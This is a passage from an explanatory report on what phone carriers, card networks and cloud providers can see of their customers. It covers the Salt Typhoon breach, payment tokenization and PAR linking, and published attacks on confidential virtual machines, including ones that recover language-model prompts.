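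With Wi-Fi calling, the phone reaches the carrier over a broadband connection, so the call doesn't need a cell. The carrier sees the connection's internet address, which seldom identifies a building unless the broadband provider identifies the subscriber. US carriers also ask customers to register a street address for emergencies, but it may be out of date or not where the caller is.

### How long carriers keep the records

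The FBI guide includes a table of retention periods as of March 2019. It is old, but unusually detailed.

| Record | AT&T | T-Mobile | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call detail records | 7 years | 2 years for prepaid customers, otherwise since the account opened | 1 year |
| Cell used for a call | 7 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Cell used for data | 7 years | Not kept | 1 year |

Letters from the carriers give somewhat different periods. In those quoted in *Here's how long your wireless carrier holds on to your location data*, AT&T said it kept call detail records, including cell locations, for five years, and other information about where a device is or was for up to 13 months. T-Mobile said it kept cell locations for up to 24 months. AT&T may have shortened its period since 2019, or the period may be counted differently in the two documents. A civil-liberties lawyer told Vice (2021) that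 he could think of no business reason for keeping records as long as AT&T did.

Carriers delete their most precise records soonest. They may keep timing data for only several days, according to SWGDE's draft, and US law sets no minimum retention period. The police can order a carrier to preserve the data, but they have to do so before the carrier deletes it.

### What the Salt Typhoon intruders took

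Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials have linked to the Chinese government, broke into several telecom companies. What the group took gives a good idea of how useful a carrier's access is to an outsider. A joint statement by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists customers' call records, the private communications of a "limited number" of people (mostly in government or politics), and information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. The FBI (2025) later repeated all three in an April appeal to the public for tips.

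Most of the stolen data was call records. A senior FBI official said at a briefing reported by Cybersecurity Dive that the hackers had taken a large amount of data on where, when and with whom customers communicated, mostly in the Washington area. This data contained no audio or text, but the hackers obtained both for selected targets. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* cites a White House official's statement that the hackers had recorded calls of "very senior" political figures. The joint statement doesn't say how many victims there were, and at the time of the briefing officials still didn't know the full extent of the damage.

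The difference in scale fits what carriers store. An intruder can copy years of stored call records at once but has to capture most conversations as they happen. Ordinary calls and texts would explain the stolen content without any break in end-to-end encryption, though the official statements don't specify which services the victims used.

Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the hackers also reached the systems that handle wiretap requests. Those requests could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI was watching. The breach also illustrates a long-standing objection to lawful interception, which is that a system built to copy calls for the police will copy them for anyone who gains control of it. The objection is strong here, although carriers would have held the stolen call records even without a wiretap system.

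Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the networks are now secure. Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon had refused to hand over the security reviews they cited as proof, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026). The FCC had responded to the Salt Typhoon hacks by requiring carriers to secure their networks, then replaced that rule with voluntary agreements.

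In March 2026 the FBI found suspicious activity on its own network for managing wiretaps. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026) found no clear link to Salt Typhoon in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*. A congressional investigation reported in August that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network connections in the United States. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This is evidence about the traffic's path, but it doesn't establish that the company took part.

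*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) revealed in November that the US government had been warned four years earlier about a "perilous" situation in the national networks. The warning came in a cyber agency report that iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* describes as withheld.

### Where the carrier's view ends

A carrier can't read messages in end-to-end encrypted apps, and neither can an intruder in its network without also compromising a phone or the app's service. The carrier also can't see Alice's internet use while her phone is on another provider's Wi-Fi. But the phone usually stays registered with the mobile network, so the carrier may still know which area she is in.

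The records also don't establish who was holding the phone. A family may share one, and a prepaid phone may have no reliable name attached. Prepaid phones often come from a reseller such as TracFone, which rents capacity on another company's network. The reseller then has whatever customer details exist, while the network's owner has the records of calls and cells. SWGDE cautions that call detail records can't conclusively show who was using a device, but says they can establish patterns of use. The FBI guide recommends at least 60 days of records for that purpose. That is enough to show where a phone usually is at night and which numbers it calls most, which may identify the owner of an unregistered phone.

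## What payment networks and processors see when card numbers are tokenized

Tokenization replaces a card number (PAN) with a substitute, so that thieves who copy a shop's records can't pay with what they find. The card network still sees the amount, the time and the merchant, and it usually keeps the list that links each token to its card.

### One payment, party by party

Suppose Alice taps her phone to buy shoes for $80. The shop's terminal creates an authorisation request, a message with numbered fields that asks her bank to approve the payment. The field for the account number holds a token instead. Other fields hold the amount, the date and time, the merchant's name and location, and a code for how the terminal read the card (by tap, chip or manual entry). A four-digit category code describes the kind of business, such as 5661 for shoe shops. That code can be sensitive by itself, since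 doctors and religious organisations have their own codes.

The request passes through the shop's processor, the shop's bank (the acquirer) and the card network to Alice's bank (the issuer), as in the online purchase described earlier. A web shop often also uses a gateway, which collects payment details from the website and forwards them.

| Information | Shop | Gateway, processor and acquirer | Card network | Issuer |
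|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account identifier | Token | Token | Token and usually the PAN | PAN, often with the token |
| Amount and time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant, category and location | Its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Device | That someone tapped | That someone tapped | Which of the card's tokens, and so which phone | Usually the same as the network |
| Cardholder's name and address | If Alice gives them, as for a delivery | If the shop forwards them | Generally not | Yes |
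| Goods bought | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |

Mastercard's *Global Privacy Notice* (2026) states that the company generally doesn't need the cardholder's name or contact details to process a payment. But a stable account number still links all of Alice's payments. Her bank can match that number to her name, and a few known purchases may be enough to identify her.

An acquirer sees only payments to its own merchants, and an issuer sees only payments by its own customers. The network sees the payments it routes for all its acquirers and issuers, but not what Alice buys with cash or with a card from another network.

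### When the list of goods travels

An ordinary authorisation request contains a total but no list of goods. The bank doesn't need to know what a cardholder is buying to decide whether she can pay $80. Sometimes the merchant's name reveals the product anyway, as with a monthly payment to a dating site.

Payment networks and processors sometimes receive itemised data. Companies that give their staff purchasing cards often want descriptions, quantities and unit prices for their accounts, and merchants can attach these to the payment records. Airlines can add a passenger's name and route. In a dispute, the shop may submit the receipt as evidence. Mastercard says it may collect "items purchased" to prevent fraud and resolve disputes. Visa's *Global Privacy Notice* (2026), in force since May, mentions item-level data "in some instances" but doesn't specify which.

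Card networks can also receive purchase details through online wallets. The privacy notice for Masterpass, an older Mastercard wallet, listed product codes, descriptions, quantities and prices that merchants supplied. Apple, by contrast, states that the transaction information it keeps from Apple Pay never includes what the user is buying. A company that runs a card network may also run a wallet, a fraud service or a loyalty programme, so it may have more information than the card message contains.

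### Vault tokens and EMV payment tokens

Many processors issue their own tokens, called security tokens. When Alice first enters her card number at a web shop, the processor stores the number in a protected database called a vault and gives the shop a random string in return. For her next order, the shop sends the string to the processor, which looks up the card number and sends it to the network. A thief who breaks into the shop finds only strings, which are useless without access to the shop's account at the processor, but a break-in at the vault may expose the card numbers of many shops' customers.

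EMV payment tokens replace the card number over more of the route than other tokens do. EMV is a family of technical standards for card payments, maintained by EMVCo, which is owned by American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. According to EMVCo's *EMV Payment Tokenisation*, a payment token can travel from the shop through the acquirer and into the payment network, but other tokens typically don't cross the networks. A payment token has the format of a card number, including a valid check digit, so existing systems can handle it. A token service provider issues these tokens and runs their vault. For Apple Pay, the provider is usually the payment network, according to Apple's *Card provisioning security overview*.

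A payment token also works only where its issuer allows. EMVCo's *EMV Payment Tokenisation A Guide to Use Cases* (2023) describes tokens limited to one device, tokens limited to one merchant, and guest-checkout tokens limited to a single purchase and any follow-up charges. A shop can combine both methods by storing a processor's string that stands for a payment token, which stands for the card number.

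### From adding the card to paying with it

When Alice adds her card to Apple Pay, her phone encrypts the card number and sends it to Apple. Apple decrypts it, identifies the card's network, and re-encrypts the number so that only the network or another authorised provider can decrypt it. Apple says it doesn't store the number, but its servers handle it unencrypted between decryption and re-encryption.

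The token service provider then asks the issuer to verify that the request comes from the cardholder. If the issuer approves, the phone receives a token, which Apple calls a Device Account Number, and a key for generating one-time codes. The phone stores the token in the Secure Element, a chip that keeps payment data away from the rest of the phone. Apple can't decrypt this token. If Alice adds the same card to her watch, the watch gets a different token.

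At the till, the phone gives the terminal the token and a cryptogram, a code that is valid only for this payment. The shop, the processor and the acquirer pass both along but cannot turn the token into the card number (PAN). The token service checks the cryptogram and confirms that the entry code indicates a tap. It then looks up the PAN in its vault, and the issuer uses the PAN to decide whether to approve the payment. The approval returns to the shop with the token in place of the PAN.

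Someone who later steals the shop's records gets the token and a used cryptogram. A second tap would need a new cryptogram, which only Alice's phone can produce. Typing the token into a website would also fail, because the entry code would be wrong. If Alice loses the phone, the token service can delete that token while her plastic card keeps working. If the bank replaces the card, the service can link the existing tokens to the new number without Alice doing anything.

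Tokenization requires someone to keep the mapping between tokens and card numbers. The bank that issued the card can run the token service itself, an arrangement EMVCo added to its guide in 2023, and the mapping could then stay at the bank. The network would still see the amount, the time, the merchant and a token that stays the same across purchases.

Paying by phone also involves the wallet's provider, such as Apple. In a shop, the phone sends the payment directly to the terminal, though Apple may receive the approximate time and location without the user's identity. In apps and on websites, the encrypted payment passes through Apple's servers, which decrypt it and re-encrypt it for the merchant. Apple keeps the approximate amount, date and time, the name of the app and its developer, and whether the payment succeeded. Apple says it can't tie the records it keeps to a user, but users have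 no way to confirm this.

### How PAR links the tokens again

Before tokenization, a shop could recognise a returning customer by the card number, but with payment tokens the same customer looks like a different person on each device. EMVCo (2016) introduced the Payment Account Reference (PAR) to restore "a consolidated view of transactions on a payment account" for merchants, acquirers and processors.

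The Secure Technology Alliance's *EMVCo Payment Account Reference (PAR)* (2018), a guide written with staff from Visa, Mastercard and several banks, describes how the PAR works. A PAR is a string of 29 capital letters and digits. The first four identify the BIN controller, the organisation that sets the rules for a range of card numbers, and the other 25 are unique to one card number. Every token for that card number has the same PAR. A merchant can receive the PAR with the approval, read it from the phone or card at the terminal, or request it from a lookup service. Visa's *Payment Account Reference Inquiry* (2022) describes one such service, which merchants and acquirers can use for any card number or token they hold on file.

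Nobody can pay with a payment account reference (PAR), and nobody should be able to work out the card number from it. A simple hash of the card number would be as easy to reverse as a hashed phone number. In a 16-digit card number, the first eight digits typically identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, leaving only ten million combinations for each issuer range.

Suppose Alice has put one card in the wallets of two phones, her own and her work phone, and has saved it in the web shop of a shoe chain. She makes four payments:

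| Payment | Amount | Token ends in | PAR ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe chain, first branch, own phone | $80 | 2046 | K7Q2 |
| Shoe chain, second branch, work phone | $25 | 7731 | K7Q2 |
| Shoe chain, web shop | $60 | 9158 | K7Q2 |
| Pharmacy, own phone | $30 | 2046 | K7Q2 |

In this example, one processor serves both merchants and the network runs the token service. If the chain has no other way to recognise her, such as a loyalty card, PAR changes what each party can tell from these payments.

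| Party | Without PAR | With PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe chain | Three customers, who spent $80, $25 and $60 | One card, $165 |
| Pharmacy | One customer, $30 | One customer, $30 |
| Processor | Three accounts, with $110, $25 and $60 | One card, $195 |
| Card network | One card, $195 | One card, $195 |
| Issuer | Alice, $195 | Alice, $195 |

PAR makes no difference to the network or the issuer, because both could already connect the payments. The processor can link the $80 and the $30 even without PAR, since a phone presents the same token in every shop. Whether the processor may combine two merchants' records depends on its contracts and the law.

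A PAR identifies a card number rather than a person. If Alice's partner has a second card with the same number, both people's purchases appear under the same PAR. A card with its own number has its own PAR.

Card companies present PAR as safer than the practice it replaces, which is largely true for a shop's own records, because the shop could already link purchases by card number and a stolen PAR can't be used to buy anything. But a PAR can last longer than a card number. Visa advertises one PAR "for the life of the account", and the Secure Technology Alliance lets the BIN controller decide whether the PAR changes when the card does. The card industry's security standard also doesn't require companies to protect a PAR on its own, although it still covers systems that also store card numbers, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Is Payment Account Reference as defined by EMVCo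 considered PCI Account Data*.

Guest checkout shows the loss of privacy most clearly. Without PAR, a customer who pays as a guest with a single-use token would be hard to recognise by payment details. IXOPAY's *Payment Account Reference (PAR)*, a vendor's product page, advertises PAR as a way to reveal guests' behaviour and connect their separate transactions "to a single profile". PAR can also connect a passenger's journeys on public transport. The Alliance notes that PAR may be the only way to find those journeys from a card number if the passenger taps in with a phone and has never registered with the transit agency.

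EMVCo's rules limit such uses. According to the Alliance's summary, companies may not use PAR as a consumer identifier, but they may use it for returns, reversed payments, fraud analysis, legal duties such as preventing money laundering, and other non-payment purposes that the BIN controller defines. The last category is broad enough to include loyalty programmes. Discover Global Network (2022) tells merchants that PAR makes it "easier to identify customers" across payment channels, which appears to conflict with the ban on using it as a consumer identifier. The card networks own EMVCo and can act as BIN controllers, so they largely decide how strict the limits are.

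### Bank transfers, cash and blind signatures

A bank transfer often reveals more than a card payment. The message usually includes both parties' names and account numbers, and has room for a note about the purpose, up to 140 characters in a standard euro transfer. A card network sees $90 going to a clinic, while the banks handling a transfer may read "therapy session 3 October" next to the patient's name. Banks also screen names against sanctions lists, which they couldn't do if the message were end-to-end encrypted. US rules require banks to pass on the sender's name and address with transfers of $3,000 or more.

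Switching from cards to transfers doesn't necessarily avoid the card companies. Visa (2026) has a rulebook for account-to-account payments in the UK.

With cash, the bank sees when and where Alice withdrew money but not how she spent it. In the early 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum proposed a digital equivalent, the blind signature, which lets a bank sign a digital coin without seeing its serial number.

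An example with small numbers shows how it works. The bank publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Alice chooses the serial number 5 and disguises it with a random number, 2, by computing 5 × 2<sup>3</sup> mod 33 = 7. The bank takes the coin's value from her account and signs what she sent by computing 7<sup>7</sup> mod 33 = 28. Alice divides by 2 and gets 14, which is a valid signature on her serial number because 14<sup>3</sup> mod 33 = 5. When the shop deposits the coin, the bank sees 5 and 14. It can verify the signature and check that nobody has spent the coin before, but from Alice it saw only 7 and 28. With numbers hundreds of digits long and a random disguise, the bank can't match the deposited coin to Alice's withdrawal.

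Amounts and timing can still identify Alice if she withdraws an unusual sum and spends it a minute later. Coins in fixed denominations reduce that risk. GNU Taler, a payment system built on blind signatures, hides only the buyer, so the authorities can still see merchants' income. This partly answers the usual objection that anonymous payments help criminals, though it would help less against a criminal who only needs to buy things. Taler also shows that a payment operator can prevent double spending without knowing who is paying, so what card networks see of the buyer results from how they built their system.

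### What operators may do with the records

The networks process most payments on behalf of banks and merchants. Visa says that in this role it uses personal information only as its contracts with them allow, and Mastercard describes a similar arrangement. Cardholders generally can't read these contracts. The public edition of Visa's rules for its member banks also omits proprietary information and some security details.

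Both companies also reserve the right to use data for their own purposes. Mastercard may produce anonymised and aggregated data to advise its customers on spending patterns, and may infer people's preferences. It lists artificial intelligence among its techniques for detecting fraud and developing products. Visa may generate scores for marketing, security or fraud prevention, and the information it lists includes how likely someone is to be interested in certain purchases or to be "experiencing life events". These notices describe what the companies may do across many services, from card payments to promotions, so they don't establish that either company scores every cardholder.

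In the European Union and the UK, each use of personal data needs a legal basis, which need not be consent. Visa cites the performance of contracts, including those between a cardholder and a merchant or bank, and Mastercard also relies on its "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud. In the United States, the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act generally requires financial institutions to let customers opt out before sharing their personal financial information with unrelated companies, with exceptions for purposes such as processing payments and preventing fraud.

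Visa lists government agencies among the possible recipients of personal information and says it discloses data when the law requires it. Tokenization would not prevent a network from complying, because a network that keeps the mapping between tokens and card numbers can find every payment made with a card, including those made by phone. Mastercard lets people opt out of certain processing, but each payment they make with the card still creates a record.

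## What a cloud provider can read in storage and in running machines

A cloud provider can usually decrypt the files its customers store and read the memory of the machines they rent. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them before upload. Memory is harder to protect, because a program normally needs readable data. Confidential computing hides that data from the provider's software, but researchers have found ways around both of the leading designs. Neither design is meant to withstand a provider that tampers with its hardware.

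### Who holds the storage key

Suppose the shoe shop keeps its order history as a file in a provider's storage service. The big providers encrypt such files by default, usually with two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key, which the service can store next to the file. The master key stays in the provider's key service, typically inside a hardware security module. This is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. When the shop opens the file, the key service decrypts the data key and the storage service uses it to decrypt the file.

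Server-side encryption protects a stored file from someone who steals a disk, but not from anyone who can make an authorised request. In 2019, a former Amazon employee copied data on about 106 million Capital One customers and applicants from the bank's storage in Amazon's cloud. The bank had encrypted the data, but said the intruder's access also let her decrypt it.

With a customer-managed key, the shop decides which accounts may use the master key, sees a log of each use and can disable the key. This gives it much better control over its own staff and software. But the key stays in the provider's key service, and the provider's equipment does the decrypting. Providers say that their employees can't extract such keys. Still, if a provider could change the service so that the module used the key on its behalf, it could read a file without extracting the key.

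The shop can also keep the master key outside the provider, in its own module or with another company. The provider must then request every data key from outside, and the shop can refuse. If a court orders the provider to hand over files that nobody is using, it can hand over only ciphertext. But each time the shop approves a request, the storage service handles the data key and the file in readable form and could copy them. The shop also loses access to its files whenever its module is offline.

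Only client-side encryption keeps the provider from handling readable files. The shop encrypts the file on its own computers and uploads the ciphertext. The provider can no longer search the file, scan it for malware, or recover it if the shop loses the key. Apple offers this for most iCloud data as an option called Advanced Data Protection. In February 2025, it stopped offering the option to new users in the UK after the government demanded access to encrypted data. A customer who relies on the provider's software for client-side encryption therefore depends on the provider continuing to offer it.

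| Arrangement | Where the master key is | Can the provider decrypt the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-held key | The provider's key service | Yes |
| Customer-managed key | The provider's key service, under the customer's rules | Yes, when the rules allow it or if the provider changes the service |
| Externally held key | The customer's own module or another company's | Only when the customer approves a request |
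| Client-side encryption | The customer's own systems | No |

The provider's records look much the same in all four cases. They include who pays for the account, the internet addresses people log in from, the size of each file, and when someone reads or changes it. File names usually stay readable unless the customer disguises them. If the shop uploads a 2-megabyte file called "returns" every night and then one night uploads 40 megabytes, the provider can guess that a batch of shoes was faulty. Bills also show the number and type of machines the shop rents and how long they run. A key service logs when each key is used and by which account.

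Client-side encryption works well for backups and archives. If the shop wants to analyse its orders on a machine it rents from the same provider, it has to decrypt them there, which puts both the key and the readable orders in that machine's memory.

### Why an ordinary virtual machine is readable

A provider divides each physical server among several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Software called the hypervisor controls when each machine runs, gives it memory, and connects it to the disk and the network.

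Every memory address in a virtual machine goes through two translations. The machine's own operating system translates a program's address into what looks like a physical address from inside the machine. The hypervisor's tables then map that address to a location in the server's memory chips. The hypervisor can therefore locate all of the machine's memory and, in an ordinary virtual machine, read it. It can also read the registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values a program is currently using. Whenever the virtual machine pauses, for instance to wait for the disk, the processor saves its registers where the hypervisor can read and change them.

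An administrator or program with enough privileges can copy a running machine's entire memory without the customer noticing. The copy would contain the orders in progress, the passwords of customers logging in, the private key for the shop's TLS certificate, and the key to any disk the shop had encrypted inside the machine. Providers limit this risk with background checks, access audits and separate networks. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that these are administrative controls and don't change the hypervisor's technical access.

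### How a confidential virtual machine works

AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the two main designs for confidential virtual machines, assumes that the hypervisor is hostile. It depends on the AMD Secure Processor, a small, separate processor on the same chip, which runs its own firmware.

When a confidential machine starts, the Secure Processor generates a random key for it and loads the key into the memory controller, the circuit that carries data to and from the memory chips. The data is readable inside the main processor but encrypted in memory. If the hypervisor reads the shop's memory, it gets ciphertext, and it cannot obtain the key. The keys are 128 bits long on Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP, and 256 bits long on later generations.

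The same data at the same memory location always produces the same ciphertext, so a hypervisor that can read the ciphertext could tell when data had returned to an earlier value. Researchers used such patterns in practical attacks. Current chips have an option called ciphertext hiding that stops the hypervisor from seeing the ciphertext.

Encryption also doesn't prevent the hypervisor from moving ciphertext or putting old ciphertext back. Suppose a page of the shop's memory records that a gift card is worth $80. After the customer has spent the money, a hostile hypervisor could restore the old encrypted page, and the shop's program would again read a balance of $80. SEV-SNP prevents this with a Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each 4-kilobyte page and where it belongs in the owner's memory. The processor checks the table on every memory access, blocks the hypervisor from writing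 to the shop's pages, and raises an error if the hypervisor has swapped one page for another.

The processor also encrypts the registers each time the machine pauses. The hypervisor can detect that the machine has stopped and read a code for the reason, but it cannot read the values the program was working on.

Attestation lets the customer check that a machine is confidential, since the provider could otherwise start an ordinary one without these protections and pass it off as confidential. As the machine starts, the Secure Processor computes a hash of its initial contents, called the measurement. It then puts the measurement, the firmware version and the machine's settings in a report and signs the report with a key derived from a secret that AMD builds into each chip. The shop verifies the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to AMD, and compares the measurement with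 one it has calculated from its own software. If they match, the shop can send the machine the key to its encrypted files.

A matching measurement shows which software started, but not whether it is safe. As Asad and colleagues note, a program with a backdoor still gets a valid report. The shop's customers also have to rely on the shop to check the measurement, because a browser can't tell whether the shop runs in a confidential machine.

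### Intel's version and confidential GPUs

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) provide similar protections, including a separate memory key for each machine. In place of AMD's separate security processor, TDX uses the TDX Module, software signed by Intel that runs in a protected mode of the main processor and handles every request from the hypervisor. The hypervisor can change the second set of address tables only through this module. TDX reports can also cover software that loads after the machine starts, whereas SEV-SNP's measurement covers only the launch.

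Large AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. A confidential GPU such as NVIDIA's H100 blocks the host from reading that memory and encrypts data travelling between the GPU and the confidential machine. It also produces its own attestation report. The prompt still passes through the main processor first, so a confidential GPU can keep it from the host only if the confidential machine does too.

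### What the operator still sees and controls

The hypervisor still runs the server, so it can observe a fair amount about the machines on it. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes three such signals on Intel's design: which memory pages a machine uses, when it needs more memory, and which parts of its disk it reads.

| What the operator manages | What it can observe or do |
|---|---|
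| Processor time | When the machine is busy or idle, and how often and why it pauses |
| Memory | How much the machine uses, when it needs more, and often which pages it accesses |
| Disk | Which sectors the machine reads or writes, and when, even if their contents are encrypted |
| Network | The addresses, sizes and times of packets, with the same scope for inference as a carrier has |
| The machine as a whole | Pause it, starve it of resources or shut it down |

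Neither design guarantees that the machine will keep running, since the operator controls the power supply. A customer who worries about that needs a second provider or a copy elsewhere.

### Reading prompts from memory accesses

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) shows that these signals can reveal the prompts users send to a language model inside an Intel TDX machine. The researchers, from the University of California San Diego, a German research centre and Google, recovered the prompts without reading any encrypted memory.

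Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up each one in a large table, at a location that depends on the token. The confidential machine and the host share the processor's caches, which hold recently used data, so the host can detect which small stretches of memory the machine has just used. If the host knows where each token's entry is, it can turn the sequence of locations back into text.

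The team tested this with 500 one-sentence questions, each of which the victim's service processed only once. To measure similarity, they divided the number of single-character changes needed to correct the recovered text by the length of the original or recovered text, whichever was longer, and subtracted the result from 1. Recovering "size 9 shows" instead of "size 9 shoes" would score 92%. A second test used 500 invented personal profiles as prompts and counted only exact matches.

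| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of the recovered question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The attack slowed the service so little that a user would hardly notice. The host first had to find the table in memory, which took about six hours for Llama 3.2 and required sending the service thousands of its own prompts. It would have to repeat this search whenever the service restarted. The figures in the results table assume that the search had succeeded. The host also needs to know the model's vocabulary, which is public for most models based on open ones.

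The victim was a purpose-built program on a single processor core, running models with only a billion parameters. A busy commercial service that processes many people's prompts at once would probably be harder to read. The leak occurs before the model does any work, so the model's size matters less than it might seem, and a confidential GPU wouldn't prevent it. The leak affected all three generations of Intel server chips that the team tested.

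Intel didn't change the hardware in response. Its April security announcement, *TDXRay* (2026), says developers can prevent the attack in the software they run inside the machine. Hornetz and colleagues tested one such defense, a table that produces the same pattern of memory accesses whatever token the program looks up. Signal uses the same idea to find contacts. The table made each lookup 53 to 369 times slower, but a lookup still took only microseconds, little compared with the time the model needs. *OTRO* (2026) explores another way to hide the tokenizer's accesses.

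Intel is right that software can close this leak, but developers also have to find every other part of their program whose memory accesses depend on the user's data. SparSEEty describes one they could easily miss. Some language-model servers save time by skipping the parts of the model that are inactive for a given token, and which parts they skip depends on the text. Jo and colleagues used this to recover both prompts and answers from a server in a TDX machine. Their reconstructions scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, with 1 being a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the server by 3.7% to 7.2%.

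That attack requires a copy of the base model and works only on servers that take this shortcut. Jo and colleagues also studied services that run on ordinary processors with a separate machine for each user, which is not how a large chatbot works. But the host did not need user access to the service, which makes SparSEEty harder to notice than TDXRay.

### When the host gets into the machine

Side channels let the host infer what a machine is doing. Several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP gave the host control of the machine or direct access to its memory.

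Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found in *StackWarp* that the host could corrupt the pointer a program uses to track its place in its work. This lets the host make a program skip a check or run the wrong instructions without seeing the machine's memory. The team recovered a private cryptographic key, logged in to a machine without the password, and gained full administrator rights in two ways. StackWarp affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors when hyperthreading, a common setting that lets two programs share a processor core, is on. Theobald (2026) writes in *StackWarp*, a report by the research centre CISPA, that AMD has released patches that providers can install without restarting their servers.

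Fabricked, another attack, lets the host read and change a confidential machine's memory. It requires control of the hypervisor and of the firmware that starts the server, but no physical access. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) interfered with the Secure Processor while it set up the Reverse Map Table, so that the table didn't block the hypervisor later. They could also forge attestation reports, so even a customer who checked the report carefully would have been deceived. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the attack worked every time. The researchers notified AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged the vulnerability.

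*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that requires only control of the hypervisor. It makes the Secure Processor and the main processor read different versions of the same memory, which allows the host to switch a customer's machine into debug mode. The hypervisor can then read and write the machine's memory. The researchers' page about the attack (*Staleus*, 2026) reports success on both AMD server chips tested, one Zen 4 and one Zen 5. AMD accepted that the flaw was within SEV-SNP's threat model and issued an advisory. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), from the same group, describes a third attack of this kind with a different cause.

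In November 2026, The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, that let a malicious host read data in SEV-SNP machines. Mior also lets the host change the data and fake the attestation report, but it requires control of the server's startup firmware. AMD lists fixes dated August for parts of both problems and planned to send server makers the remaining firmware in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. The provider has to install these updates, and customers depend on attestation to check whether it has.

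That check can fail on older chips. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which a Milan chip derives its signing keys. Someone with that secret can sign a report listing any firmware version, including one with every known flaw fixed. Later chips have separate certificates, so a customer can avoid this attack by rejecting reports from Milan chips.

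Intel's trusted software has had flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes one that might let a malicious confidential machine read the TDX Module's secret memory one bit at a time. Intel published an advisory about it. The larger number of complete breaks on AMD doesn't necessarily mean that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues first looked at both companies' systems but concentrated on AMD because the relevant part of Intel's was undocumented.

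SecurityWeek considers it unlikely that anyone would use StackWarp outside the laboratory, and says that only a provider's rogue employees and sophisticated intruders could. The same is probably true of the other software attacks. But confidential computing is supposed to keep these people out, so the fact that the attacks require control of the host is not a reason to dismiss them.

### Attacks on the memory hardware

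An attacker who can open the server can also record the traffic to and from its memory. TEE.fail, an attack that researchers presented in October 2025, does this with a device that fits between a memory module and its slot. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack extracted cryptographic keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, even with AMD's ciphertext hiding turned on. In some cases these included the secret keys that sign attestation reports, taken from fully updated machines. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and requires control of the server's operating system as well as physical access.

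An attestation key is more valuable than one customer's data because an attacker can use it to deceive customers of other machines. Someone who has extracted a key from a single server can run a service on unprotected hardware and still send its customers reports that look genuine. TEE.fail showed that this attack also defeats NVIDIA's GPU protection. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers' explanation that trust in the GPU protection depends on the confidential virtual machine.

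DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, needs an even cheaper device, which costs less than $200 to build. The device silently discards data on its way to the memory chip, so the processor later reads the old version as if it were current. This is the gift-card trick again, but the Reverse Map Table doesn't prevent it here, because the table controls which software may change a page and doesn't check whether the memory chip stored the change. According to The Hacker News, Intel and AMD left out a check for this, called freshness, so they could protect the large amounts of memory that cloud servers use. DDRop works against TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of Intel's older SGX technology. Like TEE.fail, it requires control of the server's software and brief physical access.

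Such access is hard for outsiders to get but routine for some insiders. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop a similar attack on an older type of memory, names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to it.

### When the host and the operator are the same company

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks are outside their threat model, the list of threats a product is designed to withstand. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for this reason. It responded similarly to side channels in its *TDXRay* (2026), classing the reported techniques as known, documented and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and advising developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

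The vendors are at least consistent, since their technical documents had already excluded these physical attacks. Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks therefore confirm the limits of the design and don't refute it. Schneier on Security objects that physical access is the very threat secure hardware should protect against. Both positions are reasonable, and which matters more to a customer depends on who owns the server.

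In most clouds, the same company owns the building and runs the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that customers therefore have to trust this company as the physical host while distrusting it as the operator of the hypervisor. The distinction often makes sense for individual employees, because administrators who manage servers remotely may never enter a data centre, and technicians who replace memory modules may have no administrator password. But TEE.fail and DDRop need both physical and administrator access, and the company as a whole has both.

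| Who wants to read the data | What they control | How well a fully updated confidential machine protects it |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor | Host software | Well, apart from side channels and undiscovered flaws |
| An administrator working remotely | Host software, perhaps the startup firmware | Well, with the same exceptions |
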